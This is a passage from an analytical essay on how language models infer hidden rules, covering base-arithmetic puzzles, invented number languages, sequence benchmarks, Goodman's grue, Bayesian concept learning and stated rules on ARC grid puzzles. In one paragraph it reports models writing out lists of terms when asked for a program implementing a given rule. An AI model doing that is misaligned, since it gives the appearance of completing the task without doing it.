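Bhattacharya and colleagues also built artificial puzzles in pairs that differed in one feature, such as the order of the digits or whether 27 is expressed as 20 + 7 or 30 − 3. GPT-4 and o1-mini solved every kind tested, while GPT-3.5 had trouble with subtraction and with bases. A larger test had 30 puzzles, two for each base from 4 to 19 except 10, with one using letters for the unknown digits and the other using random strings. GPT-3.5 solved 14, GPT-4 solved 28, and GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all 30. Bhattacharya and colleagues take this as evidence that the olympiad puzzles are hard for reasons other than their base.

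The layout of the puzzles weakens this evidence. The example they print, from the test of digit order, reads A B = 51, A C = 57, D B = 41, D C = ?. Replacing B with C adds 6 in the first two lines, so it must also add 6 to 41, and the answer is 47. In symbols, if A B means A × *b* + B in base *b*, then

D C = D B + A C − A B,

and *b* cancels out. The base puzzles also used four unknown symbols. If they had the same layout, a model could solve all 30 without ever working out a base.

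The olympiad puzzles with explicit + and × are better evidence. In these, o1-mini had to work out that *pagig* is 20, or 6 or 24 in another language, and it was nearly always right. So Bhattacharya and colleagues are probably correct that an unusual base was not enough to make o1-mini fail. The base may still have made the puzzles harder when the operators were also hidden, since naming it helped in that version.

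### Miscalculating in a known base

A solver can know the base and still get a sum wrong. In octal, 6 + 7 is 15. An answer of 13 suggests that the solver was working in base 10, while 14 looks more like an arithmetic mistake in octal.

*Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on addition in bases 16, 11 and 9. Given five worked examples, GPT-4 was right 99.1% of the time in base 10 but only 57.4% of the time across the other three bases. Incorrect rules, such as a wrong sum of two digits, accounted for 81% of its errors in base 16. Without worked examples, its accuracy across the three bases averaged 25.6%, and it tended to convert the numbers to base 10 and back, which created more chances for error.

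Zhu and colleagues tried to fix this by having the model build a library of rules. The model first worked through 900 two-digit sums with known answers and wrote down each rule it used, such as 4 + A = E in base 16, where A is ten and E is fourteen. They counted how often each rule appeared and how often the final answer was right when it did. They put the rules that scored high enough on both measures into the library and included it in the model's prompt for new sums of two to four digits. These are GPT-4's scores in per cent.

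| Sums | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|
| Base 16, two digits | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Base 16, four digits | 61.5 | 84.6 |
| Base 11, two digits | 52.8 | 88.9 |
| Base 11, four digits | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Base 9, two digits | 75.0 | 86.1 |
| Base 9, four digits | 42.3 | 65.4 |
| Average, including three digits | 57.4 | 78.4 |

The content of the rules mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the results in the library with random ones, the average fell to 23.7%. GPT-3.5 rose only from 20.8% to 24.1% with its own library and to 23.7% with GPT-4's, apparently because it kept falling back on decimal sums. (The paper's own example of a learned rule, 5 + A = E in base 16, is wrong, since five and ten make fifteen, which is F.)

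The library is closer to an addition table than to a general rule about bases. GPT-4 already produced the right entries some of the time, and the known answers helped select them. The gains therefore show that GPT-4 calculated unreliably in a base it had been told, but not whether it could have inferred the base. Familiarity still seems to affect calculation in more recent models. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) finds that models do arithmetic better when numerals appear in scripts and formats common in the data.

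### Newer models on invented and real languages

The 2025 conclusion about hidden operators no longer holds for the best models. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, invented six languages so that their number words could not have been in any model's training data. All six count in tens but build their number names differently. In Ferulian, 2,022 is *kei kero keifti sei*, with *kero* for thousand. Continental Ferulian puts the units before the tens, like the English "two and twenty", and Lurefian puts *kero* before *kei*. Claude models were given about 50 numbers with their names, including everything from 1 to 30, and had to name 500 others.

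When Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, first wrote a program to produce the names, it got almost none completely right. It also did very badly on three of the six languages when it reasoned without code. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors on four languages.

Its errors on the other two, Lurefian and a close relative, exposed a mistake by the designers. They had meant to put the word for one before "thousand" and every other multiplier after it, as in "one thousand" but "thousand two". The program that produced the examples instead put any multiplier that begins with the digit 1 in front, including 12, 150 and 163. This affects about 11% of the numbers up to 999,999. Opus 4.8's answers followed the intended rule. For 163,080, it gave "thousand 163 80", whereas the program gave the equivalent of "163 thousand 80". Li and Sproat count Opus 4.8 as right, because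 they know of no language with the program's exception.

It is less clear whether Opus 4.8's rule fitted the examples, because the paper doesn't give the rule. The examples included 10,000 and 10,001. If the program worked as Li and Sproat describe, it put ten before thousand in both, which would fit an exception for "one" and "ten" but not an exception for "one" alone. Li and Sproat had also accidentally left out the examples for 100,000, 100,001 and 200,000 in these two languages. Those examples might have made the odd exception easier to spot.

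Opus 4.8 evidently handles unstated addition and multiplication. But every language in this test was decimal, and the test had more examples than a typical olympiad puzzle, so the results don't show how well the model would do when the base is also unknown.

Real olympiad problems give indirect evidence. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that, of 31 puzzles about writing systems, o1 outscored GPT-4o on nine and scored lower on four, while people did better than both models on the difficult ones. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, gave models the new problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, and members of its jury graded the answers and explanations. Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, enough for a gold medal and fourth place among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. None of the five problems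 was about number systems; they covered spelling and sounds, colour terms, syntax, kinship and verb forms.

The jury also found that students tended to build one compact analysis of all the data, while models more often reasoned task by task. Gemini gave a wrong theory of how one language forms certain words, then switched to the correct one on a later task directly about those words. The models had been asked to explain each task separately, which probably made such contradictions more likely.

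Prior knowledge of a language could inflate these scores. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued that knowledge and memorisation often raise models' results on reasoning tests, so they disguised the spelling of olympiad puzzles. Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and background facts. Opus 4.8's automatic score fell from 60.1 to 57.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 55.8 to 50.2, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 39.4 to 46.8. These changes are all within the margin of error, but the margins are wide. The margin for Opus 4.8 runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of 10.

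### Working out a sequence or recalling it

Sequences in ordinary digits avoid the problem of notation, but many are famous, so a model may have memorised how they continue. One way to check for this is to ask for other terms. In *NumSeqBench*, Tsui (2025) showed models from 2024 five numbers and asked for the next one, a later one or the one before the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 89.7% right and GPT-4o 88.0%. Some other models did well on the next number but much worse on the number before the first, although a solver who has the rule can often find it by running the rule backwards. Accuracy on primes was fairly high even though primes are hard to compute, and Tsui wonders whether the models had simply memorised them.

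In Ganeshan's recognition test, where Llama 3.3 solved no regular sequence that it did not recognise, confident wrong answers were more common on regular sequences than on irregular ones, which have no simple recurrence (a formula that computes each term from earlier ones). Ganeshan had expected the opposite. Llama was confidently wrong on 13 of 20 regular sequences and 4 of 19 irregular ones, GPT-4o on 9 of 20 and 1 of 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 3 of 17 and 2 of 17.

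Ganeshan attributes models' confidence on regular sequences to retrieving them from memory. Llama's results count against this. It gave only one wrong answer on a sequence it reported recognising, so at least 12 of its 13 confident errors were on sequences it reported not recognising. I think a likelier explanation is that models can easily find a rule that looks right for a regular sequence, while an irregular one gives them an obvious reason for doubt.

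It would help to have a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on fame. Ganeshan proposes counting how many terms a search program needs before it can pin down the recurrence:

*n* = (*r* + 1)(*d* + 1) + *s* + *r*.

Here *r* is the number of earlier terms that the recurrence uses, *d* is the highest power of the position in its coefficients, and *s* is a safety margin, set at 2. In the Fibonacci sequence each term is the sum of the two before it, so *r* = 2, *d* = 0 and *n* = 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. If the sequence starts from 0 and a trillion instead of 0 and 1, *n* is still 7, although hardly anyone would recognise the result. The formula was exact for about 92% of the catalogued sequences whose recurrence the program found and never had to revise.

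A recurrence can fit a sequence's opening terms by coincidence. Of 1,887 catalogued sequences whose opening terms fitted a recurrence that later failed, 90% still had no recurrence after at least 40 terms. The catalogue as a whole is hard to predict even for a specialised model. *IntSeqBERT* (2026) predicts a number's size, sign and remainders, then searches for a number that matches. It found the exact last term of 19% of 10,000 sequences.

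A model can also avoid implementing a rule it has been given. The benchmark by O'Malley and colleagues supplies the definition and asks for a program, but some models sometimes just wrote out a list of terms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this on 2.8% of the recent easy sequences and 37.6% of the hard ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 3.2% and 22.0%. GPT-5 never did. These sequences were new to the catalogue, so the models may have worked out or guessed the terms rather than recalled them.

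The surest way to rule out recall is to train a model on data that doesn't contain what it will be tested on. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a small model only on the output of randomly generated programs, with no human text or numerals. When the model read numbers in counting order, it learned to write the next one, though it took longer to learn carries, such as the one from 9 to 10. They also gave it a string of a million symbols marking which positions are prime. By the end, it needed 0.28 bits to predict each symbol, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only how common primes are at that point. A predictor that also rules out even numbers would need about 0.30 bits, and one that rules out multiples of 3 as well would need about 0.25. The model had found some of the regularity in the primes from the examples alone, but it was far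 from finding the full rule.

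## Choosing among the rules that fit

The sequence 1, 2, 4 fits far more than two rules. The formula

2ⁿ⁻¹ + 832(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)

also gives 1, 2 and 4, because one of its brackets is zero at each of the first three positions. Its fourth term is 5,000. With another number *c* in place of 832, the fourth term is 8 + 6*c*, so some formula of this kind produces any fourth term at all. Showing the solver the fourth term doesn't help for long, since an extra factor of (*n* − 4) leaves that term alone and changes the fifth.

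Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, and those rules give different answers for new cases. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The competing rules can arise naturally. For example, when straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, the largest number of regions they can make inside it is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. Doubling predicts 32 for six points, but the answer is 31.

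A solver therefore needs some preference among the rules that fit, and a test designer who accepts only one answer assumes that the solver shares their preference.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of the problem. Suppose that every emerald examined before some time *t* is green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is examined before *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is then both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first rule predicts that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

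The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule it out, because which words need a date in their definitions depends on which words a language treats as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains this with a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen". The two languages mirror each other exactly, so nothing in their grammar or definitions favours ours.

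Goodman's answer was to choose "green" when both fit because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions than "grue". This describes how people choose but doesn't prove that they choose well. It also doesn't settle ordinary puzzles in which both rules are familiar, such as doubling versus adding 1, then 2, then 3. When two supported rules conflict and neither has better-entrenched terms, neither qualifies under Goodman's definitions.

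The example is easy to over-read. Goodman did not think anyone should expect blue emeralds, and "grue" doesn't require any stone to change colour. His point was that a run of matching examples can't be the whole reason for expecting a green one, because the choice of words also matters. (Saul Kripke later posed a related puzzle about which rule a person has been following, which concerns the follower more than the evidence.)

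### Weighing the candidates

Bayesian probability makes it possible to state a preference exactly. For a candidate rule *h* and a set of examples *X*,

P(*h* | *X*) = P(*X* | *h*) × P(*h*) / Σ P(*X* | *h′*) × P(*h′*).

The prior, P(*h*), is how plausible a rule *h* was before any examples appeared. The likelihood, P(*X* | *h*), is how probable the examples *X* would be if *h* were the hidden rule. Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of these products over all candidate rules gives the posterior, P(*h* | *X*), which is how plausible the rule is given the examples.

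Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, published in 1999, applied this to what researchers now call the number game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The learner sees a few random numbers that it accepts and judges which others it would accept. If a rule accepts |*h*| numbers and each example is an independent random draw from them, every draw has probability 1/|*h*|. For *n* examples, then,

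P(*X* | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ if the rule accepts them all, and 0 if it does not.

Of two rules that fit the examples, the one that accepts fewer numbers has the higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Likelihood | Compared with powers of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | – |
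| Even numbers up to 100 | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | about 4,800 times lower |
| Every number from 2 to 64 | 63 | 1 in 15,752,961 | about 12,000 times lower |
| Powers of two from 2 to 64, except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | about 2 times higher |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 | about 5 times higher |

After one example, the likelihoods favour powers of two over even numbers by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Each further example multiplies this ratio by 50/6, raising it to about 69, then 579, then 4,800 to 1 after four examples. Equivalently, if the hidden rule were "even numbers", four random draws would all be powers of two about once in 4,800 tries. A solver who initially thought "even numbers" ten times as plausible would still end up favouring powers of two by about 480 to 1.

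Only the prior can reject the rules in the last two rows. The "except 32" rule has a higher likelihood than the plain rule, and a bare list of the examples has the highest likelihood of all, because no set that contains the examples can be smaller. Tenenbaum's model rejects both by leaving them out of its 5,083 candidates, which are familiar mathematical properties and unbroken intervals such as 16 to 23. This is a reasonable model of people, but it moves Goodman's problem into the prior instead of solving it.

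To predict whether the program accepts a new number *y*, the model adds up the posteriors of all the rules that accept *y*. Suppose the only candidates are powers of two and even numbers, with equal priors. The probability that the program accepts 10 is about 11% after the single example 16, and 0.02% after all four examples.

Tenenbaum's eight participants showed the same sharpening. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, slightly higher for numbers that seemed more like 16. After seeing four powers of two, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or 1. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they gave ratings that fell with distance from the examples. The full model's predictions matched the ratings well (*R*² = 0.91). The match was worse for a version that ignored the size of each set (0.74) and for one that used only the smallest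 set that fit the examples (0.47).

All of this depends on the examples being drawn at random from the numbers that fit the rule, which *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, a teaching text, calls "strong sampling". Suppose someone had instead picked four numbers without regard to the rule and asked the program about each. Four acceptances would be certain under any rule that accepts those numbers, so smaller sets would have no advantage.

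Many hidden-rule tasks are closer to this second case. A rule for a sequence fixes the number at every position, and a rule for a grid puzzle fixes the output for every input, so every rule that fits gives the examples a probability of 1. The likelihood eliminates the rules that don't fit but is the same for all those that do, so the choice between doubling and the other remaining rules depends entirely on the prior.

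### The number game with language models

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to the 2024 model o1-mini. They used 255 sets of one to four examples from an existing collection of human answers. For each set, they had o1-mini answer yes or no to whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged to the same concept, and averaged its answers over ten runs. The human figures are averages of yes-or-no answers from at least nine people.

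Given three or four examples, o1-mini behaved much like people, but given only one, it usually accepted just that number. People who saw a single number also accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a property with it, such as other multiples of 5.

Bazigaran and Sohn then fitted the Bayesian model to each set of answers. One setting, λ, is the share of the prior that goes to mathematical rules, with the rest going to intervals. The best value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, so the best fit to o1-mini's answers gave intervals no weight. The gap is small, and the value for people is unsettled, since Tenenbaum used 0.5 and an online lesson by the Gureckis Lab starts from two thirds.

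They also removed parts of the model one at a time. The table gives the average distance between each version's predictions and the actual answers, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible).

| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, λ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, best settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the size of each set | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
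| Uses only the rule with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version that always picks the rule with the highest likelihood matched o1-mini best and people worst. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini commits to one rule while people weigh several, and that this explains its failure to generalise from one example. The candidates include intervals one number long, so the smallest set that contains 15 is 15 alone, and a solver that always picks the smallest set will reject every other number.

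A solver that considers dozens of rules could also say no to everything except 15 in all ten runs, if it found every other number less than 50% likely and gave the likelier answer each time. The human results are averages across people, so they would look graded even if each person had settled on one rule and those rules differed. Tenenbaum's participants gave probabilities instead of yes or no, which makes his results better evidence that individuals weigh several rules. Asking o1-mini for probabilities would have made the comparison much more informative.

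In the human column, dropping the size principle from the basic model slightly improved its match with people, from 0.36 to 0.33. This larger collection therefore gives the size principle little support, although Tenenbaum's data supported it.

The other models in the study did worse than o1-mini. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to go beyond the examples, and the small Llama-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly every number or none. These models are now old, but the *CogGym* item with 15, 39 and 35 suggests that newer ones still lean towards mathematical rules. Three models from 2026 accepted 41 because it is odd, while most people doubted it. If the numbers run up to 100, 50 are odd but only 25 are from 15 to 39. The likelihoods of the three examples then favour the interval, which excludes 41, by 2³, or 8 to 1. People's doubts were therefore reasonable, but the models' answer was also reasonable for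 a solver who strongly expected a mathematical rule beforehand.

### Simplicity depends on the language

The usual prior favors simpler rules, following Occam's razor. This eliminates the formula with 832 in it, which is doubling plus a useless extra term. It helps less in choosing between doubling and its ordinary rival, because which one is simpler depends on how the solver writes rules down.

In a language of polynomials (sums of multiples of *n*, *n*² and so on), 1 + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 is short and doubling has no exact expression. In a language that can refer to the previous term, doubling is the shorter rule. In binary notation the sequence is 1, 10, 100, and almost anyone would say "add a zero". Goodman's two languages are the extreme case, since "green" is a single word in one and has to be defined with a clause about dates in the other.

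A mathematical result limits how much the choice of programming language can affect the length of a rule's shortest program. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using a translator of fixed length, so the shortest program in one language can be longer than the shortest in the other by at most the length of the translator. This bound is useful for long rules. But when a puzzle's rival rules are only a line or two each, the translator may be longer than either of them, in which case the bound doesn't settle which rule is simpler.

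A preference for simple rules often favours broad ones, so it can conflict with the size principle, which favours narrow ones. For example, "even numbers" is at least as simple as "powers of two" but accepts far more numbers.

People's mistakes suggest that they lean towards short rules. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) translates the wrong rules people inferred into programs and compares them with a hand-written program for each target rule. The programs for the wrong rules were 19.1% shorter on average. Some of this difference arose because the procedure itself tended to shorten programs, but programs that gave the correct output were only 5.2% shorter. The difference grew with the length of the target program. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead a solver away from the hidden rule, especially when that rule is complicated.

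### Whether models prefer the simpler rule

In a small experiment in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), GPT-4 saw inputs labelled true or false. Two functions were possible explanations for the labels, one simpler than the other. When both fitted the examples, GPT-4's answer for a new input on which they disagreed matched the simpler function. When only the more complex function fitted, its answers agreed more with that one. A sensible prior should produce this pattern, favouring the simpler rule until the examples contradict it. The experiment measured GPT-4's predictions, not any rule it stated.

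The results were less clear when models stated their rules. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, generated small fictional worlds in which categories contain other categories, as mammals include rodents and rodents include rats. They hid some facts about each world, gave the model observations that those facts would explain, and asked it to propose the missing facts. The categories had invented names such as "wumpus" so that the model could not rely on recall. One of the paper's illustrations uses real animals instead, and its three hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals.

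Sun and Saparov score each answer in two ways. It has weak accuracy if it explains every observation, and strong accuracy if it exactly matches the hidden facts, which by design are the simplest explanation. They also compute a quality score,

*q* = (average uses per proposed fact) / (average uses per hidden fact),

where a "use" is one appearance in the proof of an observation. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0. In the animal example, each hidden fact has three uses. Suppose a model replaces "all rodents are mammals" with separate statements about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five statements have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses, an average of 2, so *q* is 2/3. A model that just repeated the observations would average one use per statement and score 1/3.

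With one hidden fact and a shallow hierarchy, every model tested scored above 80% both at explaining the observations and at matching the hidden fact (strong accuracy). The two scores diverged with several hidden facts and deeper hierarchies. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4 explained the observations almost perfectly in the shallower worlds but matched the hidden facts noticeably less often, and strong accuracy fell faster as the hierarchy deepened. Common errors were adding unnecessary statements, repeating observations as if they were explanations, and reversing a relation, as in "all mammals are cats". Giving the models eight worked examples from equally deep hierarchies improved strong accuracy in the harder worlds.

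Some answers that lose marks here are no worse as inferences. If someone knows only that rats and squirrels are mammals, it is risky to conclude that all rodents are, and more cautious to make separate statements about rats and squirrels. But an answer that reverses a relation is clearly wrong, and one that repeats an observation explains nothing.

### Listing all the rules that fit

A solver who knows that the examples leave several possibilities open should be able to name them. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with puzzles small enough for a program to list every valid answer. In one type of puzzle, disturbing A affects B and C, while disturbing B affects only C. The diagram A → B → C explains this, and so does the same diagram with an extra arrow from A to C. In another type, the solver sees stacks of blocks from above and must describe arrangements that would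 look the same from there. Three occupied squares with stacks up to three blocks high allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements.

Each model made as many proposals as there were valid answers. Chen, Lin and colleagues measured the share of proposals that fitted (validity), the share that didn't repeat earlier ones (uniqueness), and the share of all valid answers that the model found (recovery). With 27 block arrangements, GPT-5 recovered 98.8%, Claude Opus 4 48.7% and GPT-4o 14.3%. The researchers then tested the three strongest models on larger sets.

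| Model | Validity in both larger tests | Recovery, 125 block arrangements | Recovery, 160 diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 64.8% | 72.4% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 79.2% | 57.7% |

Every proposal fitted, but between a fifth and two fifths of them were repeats. The paper describes the proposals as independent samples in one place, but elsewhere describes a model that receives its earlier proposals. The near-perfect scores on 27 arrangements imply that the models could see their earlier proposals, because 27 independent draws, even if uniform, would find only about 64% of the arrangements on average. The models therefore repeated proposals they could already see. A program with three short loops could list all 125 arrangements, and the models' difficulty looks more like trouble working through such a long list in order than an inability to imagine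 alternatives.

In the third kind of puzzle, models write logical formulas that connect two yes-or-no inputs to an output, and they strongly prefer short ones. In the hardest version, 96% to 100% of the valid formulas from each of the seven models used at most three operators. No model found any of the valid formulas with four or five. Allowing three times as many proposals didn't reliably help. When asked for formulas of a stated length, four models found some of the longer ones, including Grok 4, which found 17% of them, but three of the seven models recovered fewer formulas overall.

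This failure matters less than the zero makes it seem. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so only 2⁴ = 16 different functions exist. Chen, Lin and colleagues merge formulas that differ only in simple ways, such as the order of their parts, and count the others separately even when they always give the same output. In one puzzle, a single observation left 40 valid formulas, which can represent at most eight functions. Gemini found 23 of the 40 and Grok 4 found 22, so either could have covered every possible prediction. The missing formulas would matter to a biologist who reads each one as a different mechanism, but not to someone who only wants to predict the next case.

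### When a wrong answer is another valid rule

A solver who answers 7 after 1, 2, 4 can fairly object to being marked wrong. But some formula fits any answer, even 5,000, so an answer can't earn credit just because some rule would produce it. The tester needs to see the solver's own rule and check it against the examples. GPT-4's rule that letters with curves are positive fails this check, whatever rule the designer intended, because the positive examples E and K have no curves.

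If the stated rule fits the examples, a fair test can give credit for that and separately record whether it is the intended rule, as Sun and Saparov do with weak and strong accuracy. Alternatively, the designer can tell solvers which rules are allowed. The formula puzzles in *HypoSpace* specify the permitted operators and maximum depth, so the possible answers are finite and a program can accept every valid one. Such a test can't show whether a model shares people's preferences among valid rules, but it doesn't penalise a model for lacking them.

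Better examples also leave fewer rules that fit. Adding 8 after 1, 2, 4 would eliminate the rule that continues with 7 but not the one about regions of a circle. A second sequence under the same rule, such as 5, 10, 20, would eliminate both. When a designer can list the remaining candidates, a program can look for the example that eliminates the most. Chen, Lin and colleagues use real data on six yeast genes to show how much the choice of example can matter. Among the experiments that disabled two genes at once, one combination that killed the yeast ruled out far more explanations than the others.

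Designers can also choose test cases on which the surviving rules agree. In the B, C, D, E, K puzzle, both repaired versions of the mirror rule make U, V, W and Y negative, so those letters would be fair test cases, but H and F would not. Telling solvers whether the examples were drawn at random or selected deliberately would also help, since the size principle applies only to random draws.

Hernández-Orallo's requirement that no rival rule be about as short as the intended one is stricter than most of these measures, but it still depends on how length is measured. To learn whether solvers find the intended rule natural, a designer has to collect people's rules as well as their answers.

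## Intended and unintended rules in grid puzzles

Beger and colleagues compared three reasoning models with people on coloured-grid puzzles, looking at both their answers and the rules they stated. The study was first posted in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* and has since been retitled. When the puzzles were presented as text, the best model produced slightly more correct grids than people did but stated the rule the designers intended much less often.

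### ARC puzzles and ConceptARC

The example pairs in an ARC puzzle are called demonstrations. Grids range from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to choose the size of the output grid for the test input and fill in every cell.

A few demonstrations fit many rules, so ARC depends on solvers sharing the preferences of its designer, Chollet. He tried to rely only on knowledge that people have from birth or early childhood. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) lists the main parts of this knowledge. People see the world as made of objects that persist and move as units, they can compare sizes and small quantities, and they understand basic geometry such as lines, symmetry and containment.

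Moskvichev and colleagues noted that many of the original puzzles were hard even for people, and that solving one puzzle about counting doesn't show that a solver can count in other settings. They therefore wrote ConceptARC, a set of 160 simpler puzzles, ten for each of 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 test items.

Mondorf and colleagues divide the concepts into two groups. Eight mainly determine which objects or places matter: above and below, center, filled and not filled, horizontal and vertical, inside and outside, same and different, top and bottom in two dimensions, and top and bottom in three dimensions. The other eight mainly determine what to do: clean up, complete a shape, copy, count, extend to a boundary, extract objects, move to a boundary, and put in order. Puzzles for the same concept vary a lot. For "same and different", the rule in one puzzle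 is to keep only objects of the same shape, and the rule in another is to keep only lines that run in the same direction.

### Three labels for a stated rule

Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 items, as text and as images, with and without the ability to run Python code. They took the human rules and grids from a study by Moskvichev and colleagues, in which people saw the puzzles only as images.

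The researchers labelled each rule "correct-intended", "correct-unintended" (it fits the demonstrations but is not the intended rule) or "incorrect". The models received the grids as text. One puzzle shows several objects, and the output leaves out the top and bottom ones. Here are shortened versions of four solvers' rules for it.

| Solver | Stated rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove only the top object and the bottom object | correct-intended |
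| Claude | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | correct-intended |
| Gemini | Sort the shapes by number of cells, then by colour number, and remove the first two | correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | incorrect |

The digits that stand for colours in the text version are arbitrary, but Gemini's sorting happens to put the top and bottom objects first in every demonstration. Its rule therefore fits the demonstrations, but produced the wrong output for the test grid.

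An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the input is a line of coloured cells and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them by number and return the second smallest. This rule fits the demonstrations and happened to give the correct answer on the test grid too.

### Results on text

On the text items, o3 got 77.1% right on its first try without Python and 75.6% with Python, compared with 73% for people. About 32% of o3's correct grids without Python and about 27% with Python came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people.

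These shares cover only the correct grids. The table shows how often each model stated each kind of rule across all 480 items, as percentages for text input with Python. The percentages are calculated from the breakdown that Beger and colleagues publish. The remaining rules were missing or unclear.

| Model | Correct grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
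| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 21.9 | 30.6 |

o3's grid accuracy was 20 percentage points higher than Claude's, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. o3 produced 99 more correct grids. About half of that lead came from correct grids with the intended rule, because Claude more often stated the intended rule but then gave a wrong grid, though some of those grids were wrong only in format. The other half came from unintended rules that happened to produce the correct grid.

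o3 produced the correct grid far more often when it stated the intended rule. It was correct 264 times out of 275 (96%) with the intended rule, compared with 76 out of 137 (55%) with an unintended rule that also fitted every demonstration. Such unintended rules accompanied 61 of its 117 wrong grids. In more than half of its failures, then, o3 had found a rule that fitted the demonstrations but differed from the designers' rule, as when someone answers 7 after 1, 2, 4.

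### What the unintended rules look like

Some unintended rules use the numbers that encode the colours. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 extended the "largest" colour upward over the other one. This worked only because the colour that had to spread had the higher number in both demonstrations.

Other unintended rules replace a concept with something that tends to accompany it. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude had to find the bottom shape. It chose the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box. The rule fits because a partly covered shape loses cells, but it would fail if a thin frame lay on top of a solid square, since the frame would fill less of its box.

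Some unintended rules treat each demonstration as a separate case, and others can be right by chance because a puzzle has few plausible answers. In one puzzle, the only plausible outputs were a cyan line along the top and a cyan line down the right side, so a rule unrelated to the intended concept would still be right about half the time.

Some of the labels are debatable. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini proposed turning a magenta cell black if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for containment. But a place is outside a closed shape exactly when some path leads from it to the edge without crossing the shape, so Gemini's rule contains a valid definition of "outside". Its weakness is testing single cells instead of objects. In a solid 3 × 3 magenta block outside the shape, the middle cell touches no black,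 so it would wrongly stay magenta.

On text, unintended rules made up an average of 30% of the models' fitting rules over all concepts. They were most common for top and bottom in three dimensions (71%) and cleaning up (52%).

### How far to trust the comparison with people

One member of the team labelled each rule and a second reviewed the label. In the separate check by four annotators, Cohen's kappa was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That agreement is high enough to distinguish 27% from 7%.

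Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 text items without Python. The overall rates hardly changed between runs, but a model's rule got the same label in all three runs on only 54% to 56% of the items. Some of this variation may come from the labelling. Even so, a single unintended rule is weak evidence of how a model would approach the same puzzle next time.

The human data have more serious gaps. People described their rule only after solving an item, so there are no human rules for wrong grids. About 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, close to o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than the 20 points between 27% and 7%.

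The sample also favoured people who explain themselves well. Moskvichev and colleagues removed 55 of their 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations, such as "Nice", and another 12 for failing very easy puzzles. This was reasonable because they needed people who were trying, but no one removed a model's worst answers. The 73% also counts only first tries. With up to three tries, people's average accuracy ranged from 83% to 97% across the concepts.

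### Whether unintended rules show a lack of competence

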